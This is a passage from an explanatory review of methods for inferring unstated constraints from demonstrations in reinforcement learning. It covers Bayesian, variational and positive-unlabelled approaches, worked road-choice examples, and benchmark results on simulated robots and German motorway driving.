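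They prove that this happens if there are finitely many policies, rewards are never negative, and no other policy earns exactly as much as the demonstrator's. This guarantees little about the rule, because the cost used in the proof is just the reward, rescaled so that the demonstrator's cost equals the budget. Any policy that earns more than the demonstrator's then exceeds the budget. A learner with that cost would copy the demonstrator perfectly on this task but would have learned nothing about which actions were wrong.

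The minimum over all policies is hard to compute, so the working version of the algorithm uses a weighted average instead, with more weight on policies that behave unlike the demonstrator. This version lacks the guarantee. On one grid, a simpler version that compared the demonstrator only with the latest policy tended to cycle or diverge.

On four simple simulated tasks, the mean squared error between the true and learned costs, which lie between 0 and 1, was between 0.02 and 0.08. Gaurav and colleagues then changed one of the grids so that moves sometimes went in a random direction.

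| Chance of slipping | Error in the learned cost | Difference from the demonstrator's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.08 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.03 | 1.13 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 1.29 |

Some slipping made the learned cost more accurate, which Gaurav and colleagues attribute to the agent visiting more of the grid, but with more slipping the demonstrations became too noisy. The learner's behaviour got steadily less like the demonstrator's as slipping increased, so a more accurate constraint doesn't always come with better imitation.

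They also used recordings of traffic on German motorways. At 72 km/h, the learned cost was high when the centres of two cars were less than about 60 to 80 metres apart. At 144 km/h, the distance was 125 to 150 metres. Both are gaps of three to four seconds. The rule looks sensible, but the researchers couldn't check it because nobody knows what rule the drivers were following.

Someone also has to choose the threshold. Its value wouldn't matter if costs had no upper limit, because doubling both the threshold and all the costs leaves the rule unchanged. But Gaurav and colleagues' network can't return a cost above 1. With a threshold of 0.2 for the driver who takes road A once in ten trips, the learner couldn't double the cost of A to match, so it would have to put a cost of about 0.11 on the harmless road B instead. In their tests on two grids, higher thresholds likewise led the learner to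 put high costs on more of the grid.

### Dropping the likelihood

All these methods compare the states the demonstrator visits with those the learner's policy visits, and the two sets often overlap. For example, a driver who speeds on one stretch of a trip drives normally on the rest. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, object that Anwar and colleagues' updates push $\zeta$ both up and down in the shared states. This slows learning and can lead the network to forbid states that the demonstrator visited.

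Their solution is to learn from positive and unlabelled examples. Every demonstrated state is a positive example, because the demonstrator obeys the rule. The learner then samples trajectories from its own policy and keeps those that earn more than a demonstration from the same starting point. Each of these probably breaks the rule somewhere, but nothing shows where, so their states are unlabelled. The learner marks a state as forbidden if it is further than a chosen distance from the nearest demonstrated states, and trains an ordinary classifier to separate the forbidden states from the demonstrated ones. It also keeps the states it marked as forbidden in earlier rounds.

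This removes the likelihood calculation from the loop but keeps the planning. It also treats road C differently. C earns less than B, so the learner discards any trip along C before the comparison, which therefore gives no reason to forbid C.

When a robot can be controlled directly by velocity, Peng and Billard's method can also skip retraining a policy in every round. It instead takes a simple policy that moves the robot toward the goal, then cancels any movement across the learned boundary. In a task where a robot arm had to avoid tall cylinders, this reduced training time from 13.4 to 4.7 minutes.

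The arm entered the true forbidden region on fewer than 1% of steps with either kind of policy. However, more than half of the space the learner marked as forbidden was actually free. The result depends on the chosen distance, and at a distance of zero the learner would forbid nearly everything the demonstrator didn't visit. For HalfCheetah, Peng and Billard set the distance by guessing that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden, which is a strong assumption about a rule the learner is supposed to discover.

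### Recorded data and imagined alternatives

Sampling from a policy requires a simulator or a real environment in which the learner can make mistakes. An industrial plant, an example from Anwar and colleagues, may have neither. Offline learning avoids this requirement by using only a fixed set of recorded data. But the demonstrations contain only permitted behaviour, so the learner also needs some idea of what the demonstrator could have done instead. According to Zhang and colleagues, a 2024 method by Quan and colleagues uses a second set of records from policies that may have broken the rule. The method searches these records for behaviour that gets more reward than the demonstrations and treats it as evidence of what is forbidden. The learner itself takes no risks, but someone must already have collected the unsafe data.

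Zhang and colleagues' method needs only the demonstrations. Instead of planning and trying out a new policy, the learner uses two sources of evidence.

The first is a set of standard mathematical conditions for the best choice under a constraint, called the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions. If $c\le 0$ means "permitted", then, leaving out the terms for the dynamics, an optimal choice satisfies

$$\nabla r=\lambda\nabla c,\qquad \lambda c=0,\qquad \lambda\ge 0.$$

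If the demonstrator is strictly within the limit, $c$ is below zero, so $\lambda$ must be zero and no small change would increase the reward. A demonstrator who could increase the reward with a small change must therefore be at the limit. For example, if a driver in a hurry stays 30 metres behind a lorry when 29 metres would save time, the limit is probably 30 metres.

The second source is a set of imagined alternatives. The learner first fits a model of the dynamics to the demonstrations. It then makes small random changes to the actions in a short stretch of a demonstration and uses the model to predict what would have happened. If the altered version would have earned more, including the estimated reward for the rest of the run, the learner raises the average cost along it. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an alternative must break the constraint at some point if the demonstrator is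 optimal and the predictions are exact, because otherwise the demonstrator could have earned more without breaking any rule. The proof doesn't identify which step breaks the constraint, so the learner may also raise the cost of harmless steps.

In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the true and learned forbidden regions averaged 0.71, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.43 for Quan and colleagues' method. Zhang and colleagues counted the 15% of positions with the highest learned cost as forbidden. Because this cutoff set the region's size in advance, the score measures only how well the method located the region. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the learned constraint broke the true one 35% to 97% less often than with Quan and colleagues' method.

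A simpler version of Zhang and colleagues' method is given the form of the constraint and estimates only one number. From a single demonstration on HalfCheetah, it estimated a position limit of −2.98, when the true limit was −3. On a version of Ant with the same limit, it estimated −2.05, which would rule out almost a whole unit of safe positions. The Ant demonstration fitted the optimality conditions less well.

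The model of the dynamics also limits how accurate the imagined alternatives can be. The learner fits this model to safe behaviour, so its predictions are least reliable away from the demonstrations, where the learner most needs them to be accurate.

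## How sure can the learner be? Bayesian methods

The methods described so far return a single constraint, with no sign of how well the evidence supports each part of it. After ten trips by road B, Scobee and Sastry's learner forbids roads A and C alike, although the case against A is far stronger. A Bayesian learner instead gives every candidate constraint a probability, using Bayes' rule:

$$P(C\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)\,P(C)}{\sum_{C'}P(\mathcal{D}\mid C')\,P(C')}.$$

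$P(\mathcal{D}\mid C)$ is the same likelihood as before. The prior $P(C)$ is how plausible the constraint was before the learner saw any demonstrations, and the posterior $P(C\mid\mathcal{D})$ is how plausible it is afterwards. To find the probability that a particular road is off limits, the learner adds up the posterior probabilities of all the constraints that forbid it.

### Three trips by road B

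Suppose the learner has seen only three trips, all by B. With every road open, a driver takes B on 24.5% of trips, so the chance of three in a row is $0.245^3$, or 0.0147. The other likelihoods in the table come from the same calculation. Constraints that forbid B have a likelihood of zero, so the learner rules them out.

| Forbidden roads | Likelihood | Posterior, uniform prior | Prior if each road has a 0.1 chance | Posterior with that prior |
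|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0147 | 1.0% | 0.81 | 20.2% |
| Only A | 0.391 | 27.4% | 0.09 | 59.8% |
| Only C | 0.0194 | 1.4% | 0.09 | 3.0% |
| A and C | 1 | 70.2% | 0.01 | 17.0% |

Under a uniform prior, the four candidates start out equally plausible, so each one's posterior probability is its likelihood divided by the sum of all four likelihoods, 1.425. "A and C" has the highest posterior probability, 70%, and the probability that C is forbidden is 72%.

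Now suppose prohibitions are rare, and each road has a 0.1 chance of being forbidden before the learner sees any trips. The prior for "only A" is then $0.1\times0.9=0.09$, and the prior for "A and C" is $0.1\times0.1=0.01$. Multiplying the priors by the likelihoods gives 0.0119, 0.0352, 0.0018 and 0.0100, which add up to 0.0588. "Only A" is now the most probable, at $0.0352/0.0588$, or 60%, and the probability that C is forbidden is only 20%.

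From the same three trips, a learner therefore concludes that C is probably forbidden or probably open, depending on its prior. The uniform prior assumes that each road has a 50% chance of being forbidden, so it is less neutral than it sounds. More trips help, though much faster for A than for C. After ten trips by B, both learners are almost certain that A is forbidden, but one puts the probability that C is forbidden at 96% and the other at 72%.

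If C were a hundred-mile detour that nobody would ever take, the probability that it is forbidden would stay at 50% with one prior and 10% with the other, however many trips by B the learner saw. On a 9-by-9 grid, a learner with a uniform prior starts out expecting about 40 of the 81 cells to be forbidden. Among the cells that nobody has a reason to enter, it continues to expect half to be forbidden. A prior that makes prohibitions rare counteracts over-conservative constraints, much like Anwar and colleagues' penalty on the size of the constraint.

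*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which infers rewards, uses a uniform prior but mentions that other priors can include knowledge about the task or the demonstrator. Someone who knows that the region closes few roads should include that in the prior. Without such knowledge, it makes sense to try several priors. If the answer changes as much as it does for C, the demonstrations aren't enough to determine it.

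### Being careful, or asking

Suppose roadworks close B, so the learner has to take C or stay at home. The trip is worth 3 points, and the penalty for using a forbidden road is 10 points. If the chance that C is forbidden is 20%, the expected penalty is 2 points and the trip is worth making. At 72%, the expected penalty is 7.2 points, and the learner should stay at home. A learner that kept only the most probable constraint would treat C as certainly allowed in the first case and certainly forbidden in the second, regardless of the size of the reward or penalty.

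Averaging over all the possibilities may not be cautious enough when a mistake could hurt someone. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an alternative that researchers have used with uncertain rewards. Conditional value-at-risk, as it is called, averages over only the worst few percent of the possibilities. In the worst 10% of the learner's posterior, C is always forbidden, so a learner that planned for those cases would stay at home, even though the overall chance that C is forbidden is 20%.

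The learner could also ask someone about a road. With the uniform prior, it is already 98% sure about A, so it would gain little by asking about A, but asking about C could change its plan.

### Sampling constraints

A person can list four candidates by hand, but even a small grid has far too many to compute the sum in Bayes' rule directly. *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown, 2022) instead uses Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a standard technique that moves randomly from candidate to candidate, spending time at each in proportion to its posterior probability.

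Each candidate consists of a 0 or 1 for every state, where 1 means forbidden, and a number for the penalty that the demonstrator attaches to entering a forbidden state. At each step, the learner makes a small change, such as switching one state from permitted to forbidden or adjusting the penalty. It then works out how a demonstrator would behave under the changed candidate and how probable the demonstrations would be. The learner accepts any change that raises the posterior probability, and accepts a change that lowers it with a probability equal to the new posterior probability divided by the old one.

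On the three roads, a learner at "only A" might consider switching to "A and C". With the 0.1 prior, the ratio is $0.0100/0.0352$, so it switches 28% of the time, whereas with the uniform prior it always switches. The learner needs only these ratios, so it never has to compute the sum over all candidates. After many steps, the share of samples in which a state is forbidden estimates the probability that it is forbidden.

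Papadimitriou and colleagues compute the likelihood from the policy based on causal entropy, which allows for chance in what happens after each action. The likelihood is a product with one factor for every observed choice, so the learner doesn't need complete trips. Even a short recording of a driver passing a turning is evidence about that turning.

The penalty also makes the method more tolerant of mistakes. If one trip in ten goes by A, a method that infers hard constraints can't forbid A, but a penalty of 3 points on A only makes such trips rare. Nine trips by B and one by A are about 1,100 times as likely with the penalty as without it.

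All this takes a lot of computation. Forbidding one state can change the best route from many others, so the learner has to solve a new planning problem at every step, even when it ends up rejecting the change. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) mentions a shortcut for the similar problem of sampling rewards, which is to start from the previous policy and update it a few times. Each plan then takes less computation, but the learner still has to compute just as many.

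Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method found constraints more accurately than earlier methods and led to safer policies. They also propose a hierarchical version that infers constraints separately in different parts of the environment, then combines them to save computation. Liu and colleagues write in their survey that Papadimitriou's team started from an uninformative prior and tested the method mainly on discrete states, and that extending it to continuous states is still an open problem. If "uninformative" means that every set of states is equally plausible, the method has the same problem as the learner that put C at 72% after three trips.

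### Learning from rankings

Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, avoid repeated planning by using a different kind of evidence. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad, and the learner looks for constraints that would explain the sorting. It uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices between two options:

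$$P(\xi_i\succ\xi_j)=\frac{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}}{e^{\beta\bar r_i-m}+e^{\beta\bar r_j}}.$$

This is the probability that demonstration $\xi_i$ ranks above $\xi_j$. Here $\bar r$ is the average reward per step, including any penalties for broken constraints, and $m$ is a margin for the difference between the two groups.

The earlier method had to plan because the probability that a driver takes road B depends on every other road the driver could have taken. This formula contains only the two demonstrations being compared, so the learner only has to add up their rewards and penalties. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (2020) uses a similar shortcut to infer rewards. Its method adds up the features of each demonstration once, stores the totals, and can then run 200,000 steps of MCMC without planning.

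A ranking is stronger evidence of a constraint when it goes against the nominal reward. If each road is a single step, with $\beta=1$ and no margin, a person with no constraints would rank B above A only 27% of the time, so that ranking is evidence that A violates a constraint. The same person would rank B above C 73% of the time, so that ranking is only weak evidence that C does.

The margin $m$ accounts for how much more some rules matter than others. Papadimitriou and Brown give the example of a car that should avoid both pedestrians and tree branches. A plain ranking shows that hitting a pedestrian is worse, but not how much worse. In their method, the person also estimates how large one gap between groups is compared with another, and the learner adjusts $m$ to match. With $\beta=1$ and a margin of 2, the average rewards must differ by 4 points before the model predicts the ranking with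 88% probability, compared with 2 points without a margin.

Sorting is also less work than comparing every pair. If a person sorts 30 demonstrations into three groups of ten, the learner gets 300 comparisons between groups. But someone has to supply the bad demonstrations. This is easy in a simulator, which Papadimitriou and Brown used, but nobody should make real cars hit pedestrians to collect examples.

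In one test, a moving point had to avoid an orange region with a penalty of 10 and a red region with a penalty of 100. The learner already had features marking when the point was inside each region, so it only had to learn whether and how much each region mattered. In another version of the method, someone supplies a formula for the constraint and the learner also estimates the unknown numbers in it. Both versions return the most probable constraint, so a user who wants probabilities has to keep the samples.

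### Uncertainty in a neural network

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022), which also introduced a set of standard tests, uses variational inference for constraints represented by a neural network. Variational inference takes a simple family of probability distributions and adjusts its parameters to get as close as possible to the true posterior.

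A value of 0.5 from Anwar and colleagues' network could mean that the action is a borderline case or that there is hardly any evidence about it. The variational network instead returns two numbers, $a$ and $b$, which define a Beta distribution over how permissible the action is. For example, Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10) both have a mean of 0.9, but the first has a standard deviation of 0.09 and the second only 0.03, as though it were based on ten times as much evidence.

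The learner trains the network to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\log P(\mathcal{D}\mid\phi)]-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $\phi$ is the permissibility, $q$ is the network's distribution and $p$ is the prior. The first term is larger when the demonstrations are probable, and the second pulls the distribution towards the prior. This second term replaces Anwar and colleagues' penalty on the size of the constraint, and it affects how spread out each distribution is as well as its average.

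The variational method is faster than sampling whole constraints but loses some information. Suppose road A goes through a tunnel and over a bridge, and the trips show that at least one of the two is forbidden, but not which. A posterior over whole constraints can represent this. The variational method has a separate distribution for each state and action, so if it gives the tunnel and the bridge a 50% chance each, it implies a 25% chance that both are open, which the trips have already ruled out.

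The calculation of the second term also covers only states and actions in the data. A Bayesian learner that has no data about a road falls back on the prior, but nothing in training makes the network do this in places missing from the data, so it may be confident there without good reason.

### Choosing the confidence first

Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, object that the variational method ends up using the average of each distribution, which is 0.9 for both Beta(9, 1) and Beta(90, 10). Their learner takes a required confidence level, $\kappa$, and tries to return a constraint that has that probability of being at least as strict as the true one.

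For each trajectory $\xi$, the method finds the number $\phi^*(\xi)$ such that

$$P\big(\phi(\xi)\ge\phi^*(\xi)\big)=\kappa .$$

At 90% confidence, Beta(9, 1) gives 0.77 and Beta(90, 10) gives 0.86. The learner then plans as if these lower values were true, so the constraint starts out strict and loosens as demonstrations accumulate.

The network compares the trajectory with every demonstration. Each comparison adds a fraction between 0 and 1 to a count for "feasible" and another to a count for "infeasible". The two counts set the shape of the Beta distribution, so more demonstrations can make it narrower.

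The user also specifies how much reward the policy should earn. With few demonstrations, the constraint is so strict that the policy earns little. If the policy earns less than the target, the learner reports that it needs more demonstrations, and the process repeats. The user could instead accept a lower confidence level.

Subramanian and colleagues tested this on Walker, a simulated two-legged robot that had to stay on one side of a line. They required 80% confidence and gave the learner 100, 200 and then 300 demonstrations. The reward rose each time, and the policy ended up breaking the true constraint in fewer than 20% of runs. When they used 150 demonstrations and raised the confidence level from 30% to 50%, 70% and 90%, violations and reward both fell. On four of five simulated robots, the violation rate at 70% confidence fell below 30%. The exception was a pendulum on a cart, where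 all the methods they tried did badly.

The signal to collect more demonstrations can mislead, though. If the reward is low because the true rule makes the target impossible, the learner would keep requesting demonstrations that couldn't help.

The violation rates are also weak evidence that the stated confidence is accurate. At 70% confidence, the learned constraint should be at least as strict as the true one at least 70% of the time. But if every learned constraint were slightly too loose, each policy might still break the true rule in only 10% of runs. The violation rate would look excellent even though no learned constraint was strict enough.

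Another problem is that training scores the network only on $\phi^*$. A wide distribution with a high average can have the same $\phi^*$ as a narrow one with a lower average, so the fit to the demonstrations doesn't determine how wide the distribution should be. The width depends largely on how the network is designed to turn comparisons into counts. Subramanian and colleagues warn that the method can't guarantee that a policy will never break the true constraint, and that it assumes the demonstrators make no mistakes.

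### Scarce data and random outcomes

More demonstrations can't remove every kind of doubt. If the lifting bridge is up half the time at random, a thousand recorded trips won't tell a driver whether it will be up on the next one. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Doubt about whether the bridge road is forbidden is epistemic uncertainty, because the answer is fixed and more data could reveal it. A learner should handle aleatoric uncertainty by allowing for bad luck, and epistemic uncertainty by asking or collecting more demonstrations.

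A single probability doesn't separate them. Liu and colleagues' survey describes a 2024 method by Xu and Liu that does so by comparing several versions of the constraint network, which it gets by randomly switching off parts of the network. If $p_k$ is the probability that version $k$ gives for a trajectory being feasible, and $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a prediction is, then the epistemic part is

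$$I=H\Big(\frac{1}{M}\sum_k p_k\Big)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_k H(p_k).$$

Suppose every version predicts 50%. The average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and so does each separate prediction, so $I$ is zero. Under every version, the outcome is a coin toss. Now suppose half of them predict 0% and half predict 100%. The average is again 50%, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of zero. $I$ is therefore 1 bit, which means the predictions differ in a way that more data could resolve.

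Xu and Liu train the learner to reduce $I$. They also generate trajectories that differ from those in the data, label them as feasible or infeasible, and add them to the training set. This may help the network use the demonstrations it has, but no demonstrator produced the new trajectories or their labels. The versions could therefore come to agree about a road without any new evidence of whether drivers may use it.

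### Are the probabilities right?

A learner is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often things turn out to be true. For example, about 80% of the trajectories it rates as 80% likely to be feasible should be feasible. A learner can be right about most roads and still be badly calibrated, which matters if someone will weigh its probabilities against a loss of 10 points.

Subramanian and colleagues checked this for their own method and the variational one. They simulated 500 trajectories for each robot, half of which broke the true constraint, and sorted them into five groups by predicted probability. They measured the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the predictions and the true results. Their method had a smaller error on four of the five robots and a similar one on the pendulum. They think their method benefits from direct comparison with the demonstrations,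 while the variational method's approximations can be wrong by any amount.

The test's result depends on the even split between feasible and infeasible trajectories. Suppose that, with this split, 80% of the trajectories the network rates at 80% really are feasible. If the same network rated trajectories from a policy for which only one in ten was feasible, only about 31% of those rated at 80% would be feasible. A reward-seeking learner could easily have such a policy early in training. The test also checks the ratings of individual trajectories, not the claim that the whole constraint is strict enough 70% of the time.

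Work on learning rewards gives another reason to be wary of variational estimates. In *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the learner uses its uncertainty to decide which demonstration to request next. The researchers found a variational method's uncertainty estimates too unreliable for this, so they used MCMC instead, rerunning it from scratch after every new demonstration.

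## How well do the methods do in tests and on human behaviour?

A neural network that scores every state and action is hard to check by reading its weights, so researchers usually train a policy to obey the learned constraint and then watch how it behaves.

### Keeping score

In their 2022 benchmark, Liu and colleagues give this policy two scores. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the policy breaks the true constraint. The feasible reward is the reward it collects before its first violation. A robot that stands still has a perfect violation rate, and a robot that earns 500 points before crossing the line keeps all 500, so neither score means much without the other. (In the captions to their results, they describe the feasible reward as the reward from runs without any violation, which would give the second robot nothing.)

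Papers also count violations differently. Suppose a robot enters a forbidden area for one step in every run of 1,000 steps. Its violation rate is 100% if researchers count the runs that contain a violation, but 0.1% if they count time steps, as Zhang and colleagues do in their mazes.

The mazes also show why total reward can be misleading. In one maze, a planner that knew the true forbidden region scored −58, while a planner using the constraint inferred by Quan and colleagues' 2024 method scored −46. The second planner scored higher because it spent 17% of its time steps in the forbidden region.

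Violations can also occur when the constraint is correct. Even with the true map, the planner broke the rule on 2% to 6% of time steps in three of the four mazes, because the controller following the planned route could clip corners. Liu and colleagues warn that the usual training method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, may also produce a policy that breaks a correct constraint.

If the researchers wrote the constraint themselves, they can also compare it directly with the learned one. A common measure is the area that both constraints forbid divided by the area that at least one of them forbids. If the true constraint forbids ten cells and the learner forbids those and ten harmless ones, the overlap is 0.5. The policy may still behave perfectly if the best route doesn't cross the harmless cells. On a 7-by-7 grid, Liu and colleagues found that most methods reproduced the demonstrator's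 behaviour well, but the learned constraints differed a lot from the true ones and usually forbade too much.

Testing the learned constraint in new environments can expose such errors. *ILCL* (2025), which learns logical rules for how events unfold over time, generated 4 to 10 new environments for each of three tasks. It trained a new policy in each one under the learned constraint, then ran that policy 1,000 times with different starts or goals. If the learner had wrongly forbidden a harmless cell, that cell might be on the best route in one of the new environments, and avoiding it would lower the reward.

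### The 2022 benchmark

Five of the tasks in Liu and colleagues' benchmark use simulated robots. HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker must not go more than three units behind the start, Swimmer must not go more than half a unit ahead, and a cart balancing a pole must not go too far left. Each limit blocks the direction that earns more reward. The cart earns ten times as much reward per step just before the forbidden area as on the right. Liu and colleagues chose the limits so that an agent unaware of them would break them. The benchmark therefore doesn't test how well the methods find rules that people rarely have a reason to break.

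In the other two tasks, an agent drives one car on a motorway while the surrounding traffic follows recordings from Germany. It has to reach its destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time. In one task it must also stay below 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and in the other it must keep at least 20 metres from other cars.

Liu and colleagues produced demonstrations by training agents that knew the true constraint and keeping only the runs that obeyed it. These agents didn't always get the highest possible reward. On some of the easier tasks, a policy trained on a learned constraint did better than one trained on the true constraint.

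Liu and colleagues compared four methods. Two were the maximum-entropy method, in Anwar and colleagues' extension for continuous states, and their own variational method. The third trained a plain classifier to separate the demonstrations from the learner's own runs. The fourth, an adversarial method, also learned to separate the two, but it subtracted a penalty from the reward when behaviour was unlike the demonstrator's, instead of planning under a constraint. The table gives the violation rates with their reported standard deviations.

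| Task | Adversarial | Classifier | Maximum entropy | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0% | 47% ± 24 | 40% ± 24 | 0% |
| Ant | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2% ± 2 |
| Cart and pole | 100% | 58% ± 23 | 73% ± 17 | 39% ± 22 |
| Walker | 0% | 0% | 19% ± 17 | 7% ± 7 |
| Swimmer | 42% ± 23 | 84% ± 14 | 88% ± 12 | 59% ± 23 |
| Driving, speed | 14% ± 9 | 33% ± 15 | 31% ± 15 | 24% ± 12 |
| Driving, distance | 19% ± 11 | 33% ± 15 | 41% ± 17 | 31% ± 15 |

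The adversarial method had the lowest rate, or tied for it, on every task except the cart. But on Walker it earned a feasible reward of only 28, compared with 127 ± 52 for maximum entropy. In the driving tasks it left the road much more often than the other methods and earned feasible rewards of −19 and −17, while the others earned between −1 and 5.

The variational method had the highest feasible reward on four of the seven tasks, though sometimes by a small margin. With the distance rule, for example, it earned 4.6 ± 11.7 and the classifier earned 3.8 ± 11.3. Liu and colleagues concluded that no method was consistently the best. None of the methods could reliably prevent collisions.

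These results are from 2022, and each true constraint was a simple limit on one quantity, although the driving agent had to find that quantity among 76 inputs. Liu and colleagues' later survey lists more robot tasks with limits on speed, thigh angle or how fast a leg turns.

In another of the benchmark's tests, Liu and colleagues made the demonstrators act randomly at times, so that 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the rule. The learners' policies broke the rule more often as this share rose. Maximum entropy did best, but even its results were much worse at 80%. Drivers who speed or follow too closely could cause the same problem in real traffic data.

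### Newer comparisons

Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, retested two of these methods against a new one, SafeQIL. They object that Anwar and colleagues' method multiplies together the permissibility scores of all the steps in a run, so one low score can make the score for the whole run low. An agent that has taken such a step then has little to gain from returning to safety.

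SafeQIL judges each step separately and never produces an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state $s$ belongs among the demonstrated states. The agent's reward for a step is then

$$R=\phi(s)\,r(s,a)+\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\log\phi(s).$$

If the task reward $r$ is 1, a state with $\phi=0.9$ has a reward of 0.89, and one with $\phi=0.1$ has a reward of −1.97. The value of an action, $Q(s,a)$, is the expected discounted sum of these rewards from that step on, so an action that leads back towards the demonstrated states has a higher value than one that leads further away. In states unlike the demonstrations, the learner also lowers any $Q$ that is above the value of a demonstrated step chosen for comparison. This is meant to stop a large task reward from drawing the agent into states the demonstrator never visited, but it also discourages the agent from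 entering safe states that are missing from the demonstrations.

Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a collection of simulated tasks in which unsafe behaviour incurs a cost. For each task, they recorded 40 runs by a person using a keyboard. The table shows average reward, then average cost. "Imitation" is a method that rewards the agent only for resembling the demonstrator.

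| Task | SafeQIL | Variational | Imitation | No constraint | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal past obstacles | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 | 7.2 / 45 | 27.5 / 49 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 | 11.9 / 34 | 58.8 / 392 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 | 0.1 / 98 | 19.5 / 299 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 | 0.8 / 88 | 1.5 / 245 | 7.5 / 0 |

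SafeQIL's average cost was lower than that of Anwar and colleagues' method on every task. To choose an overall winner on each task, Papadopoulos and Vouros divided each method's percentage reduction in cost by its percentage loss of reward, both relative to the agent with no constraint. By this measure, SafeQIL won on the goal and button tasks, the variational method on the circle task, and imitation on the pushing task.

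SafeQIL wins only narrowly on the button task. On plain averages, imitation has the better ratio, 0.68 to SafeQIL's 0.64. SafeQIL comes out ahead only when the calculation also penalises variation between training runs, and its own cost varied a lot, at 70 ± 73 over three runs. Papadopoulos and Vouros also tuned all the methods to improve the trade-off between reward and cost, which someone who didn't know the true rule couldn't do, because they couldn't measure the cost.

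The person had no cost on any task and got more reward than SafeQIL on three of the four. So the tasks could be done safely, but none of the methods learned to do so from 40 examples.

Zhang and colleagues' October 2026 comparison used different tasks and rival methods, so it can't show whether their method is better than SafeQIL. On their Walker task, an imitation method broke the rule less often than their policy did, but got much less reward.

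### Who gave the demonstrations?

In the driving tasks of the 2022 benchmark, the demonstrators were trained agents obeying a limit that the researchers had written, and human drivers supplied only the surrounding traffic. This didn't test whether an agent can infer the constraints that human drivers follow, although Liu and colleagues' survey gives that as the tasks' purpose. Liu and colleagues explain that they couldn't use real drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows the exact rules those drivers follow, so there would be no correct answer to score against.

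The researchers didn't choose the limits to match what people do, either. At the recordings' average speed of about 30 metres per second, the recommended two-second gap is 60 metres. When they tried that as the constraint, even an agent that knew the rule kept driving off the road to maintain the gap, so they chose 20 metres, which is two-thirds of a second at that speed. They also rejected a speed limit of 35 metres per second because the car was already going faster at the start of many recordings.

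Papadopoulos and Vouros used a human demonstrator, but the simulator defined what was unsafe. Their results suggest that human demonstrations bring their own problems. When they repeated two of the tasks with two, four and eight times as many demonstrations, most methods generally got worse. On the pushing task, SafeQIL's average safety cost rose from 57 with the original 40 demonstrations to 100 with 160.

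Papadopoulos and Vouros suspect that the person's strategy drifted, since they recorded the extra runs on later days. The demonstrations would then contain different actions in nearly identical situations, and a learner would have to fit one policy to all of them. The average reward of the demonstrations on the pushing task rose from 7.5 in the first 40 runs to 9.0 over all 320, so the person seems to have improved with practice. But they didn't test this explanation, and the pattern has exceptions. On the goal task, SafeQIL earned about twice as much reward with 160 demonstrations as with 40, at the same average cost.

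Scobee and Sastry also knew the constraint behind their volunteers' demonstrations, which was an obstacle they walked around. But nobody knew what rule the drivers followed in Gaurav and colleagues' study of German motorways.

### Checking a rule nobody wrote down

The three-to-four-second gap learned from the German motorways is longer than the two-second gap recommended in some written advice. Drivers might be more cautious than the advice requires, the traffic might have been light enough that few drivers had any reason to get closer, or the learned constraint might be over-conservative.

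Another check is whether the constraint predicts trips the learner hasn't seen. This can catch a rule that drivers often break, but a false rule may still pass. For example, Scobee and Sastry's method wrongly forbade three squares, and doing so improved its predictions.

Researchers could also ask the drivers. If most of them said that a two-second gap was fine and that they had never needed to get that close, the learned rule would be wrong. But Papadopoulos and Vouros point out that experts often can't put their constraints into words.

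Liu and colleagues' survey suggests further uses in healthcare and sport. In healthcare, a learner might use treatment records to infer limits on drug doses and on sudden changes in dose. Suppose one hospital's records never show a dose above 50 milligrams. Doctors may consider a higher dose dangerous, or no patient may have needed one. Telling these apart requires knowing when a higher dose would have helped, and the records may leave out some of what the doctor saw. Comparing the inferred limit with published dosing guidelines would catch some mistakes, but it couldn't confirm a limit that doctors know only from experience.

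The survey notes that in sport, players often put short-term preferences ahead of the long-term goal. A learner could mistake these preferences for rules. It would also have to take opponents into account, since a footballer who doesn't shoot may have a defender in the way. Many of the rules of sport are written down, so researchers could check whether a method rediscovers the offside rule from match records before trusting it to find an unwritten one.

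The survey calls all of these potential applications and says that most tests so far have been in simulation. Those tests measure whether a method can find a boundary when the demonstrator respects it and the reward is known, but not how much the boundary matters to anyone. A driver might keep a three-second gap to avoid a crash, to avoid a fine or just for comfort. All three reasons produce the same recordings, but a driver taking an injured passenger to hospital would probably give up comfort long before accepting a serious risk of a crash.

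## What do demonstrations leave undetermined?

Demonstrations can leave both the constraint and the reasons for it ambiguous. If two different rules would lead a sensible demonstrator to behave identically, no number of demonstrations can distinguish them.

### Rules that nobody has a reason to break

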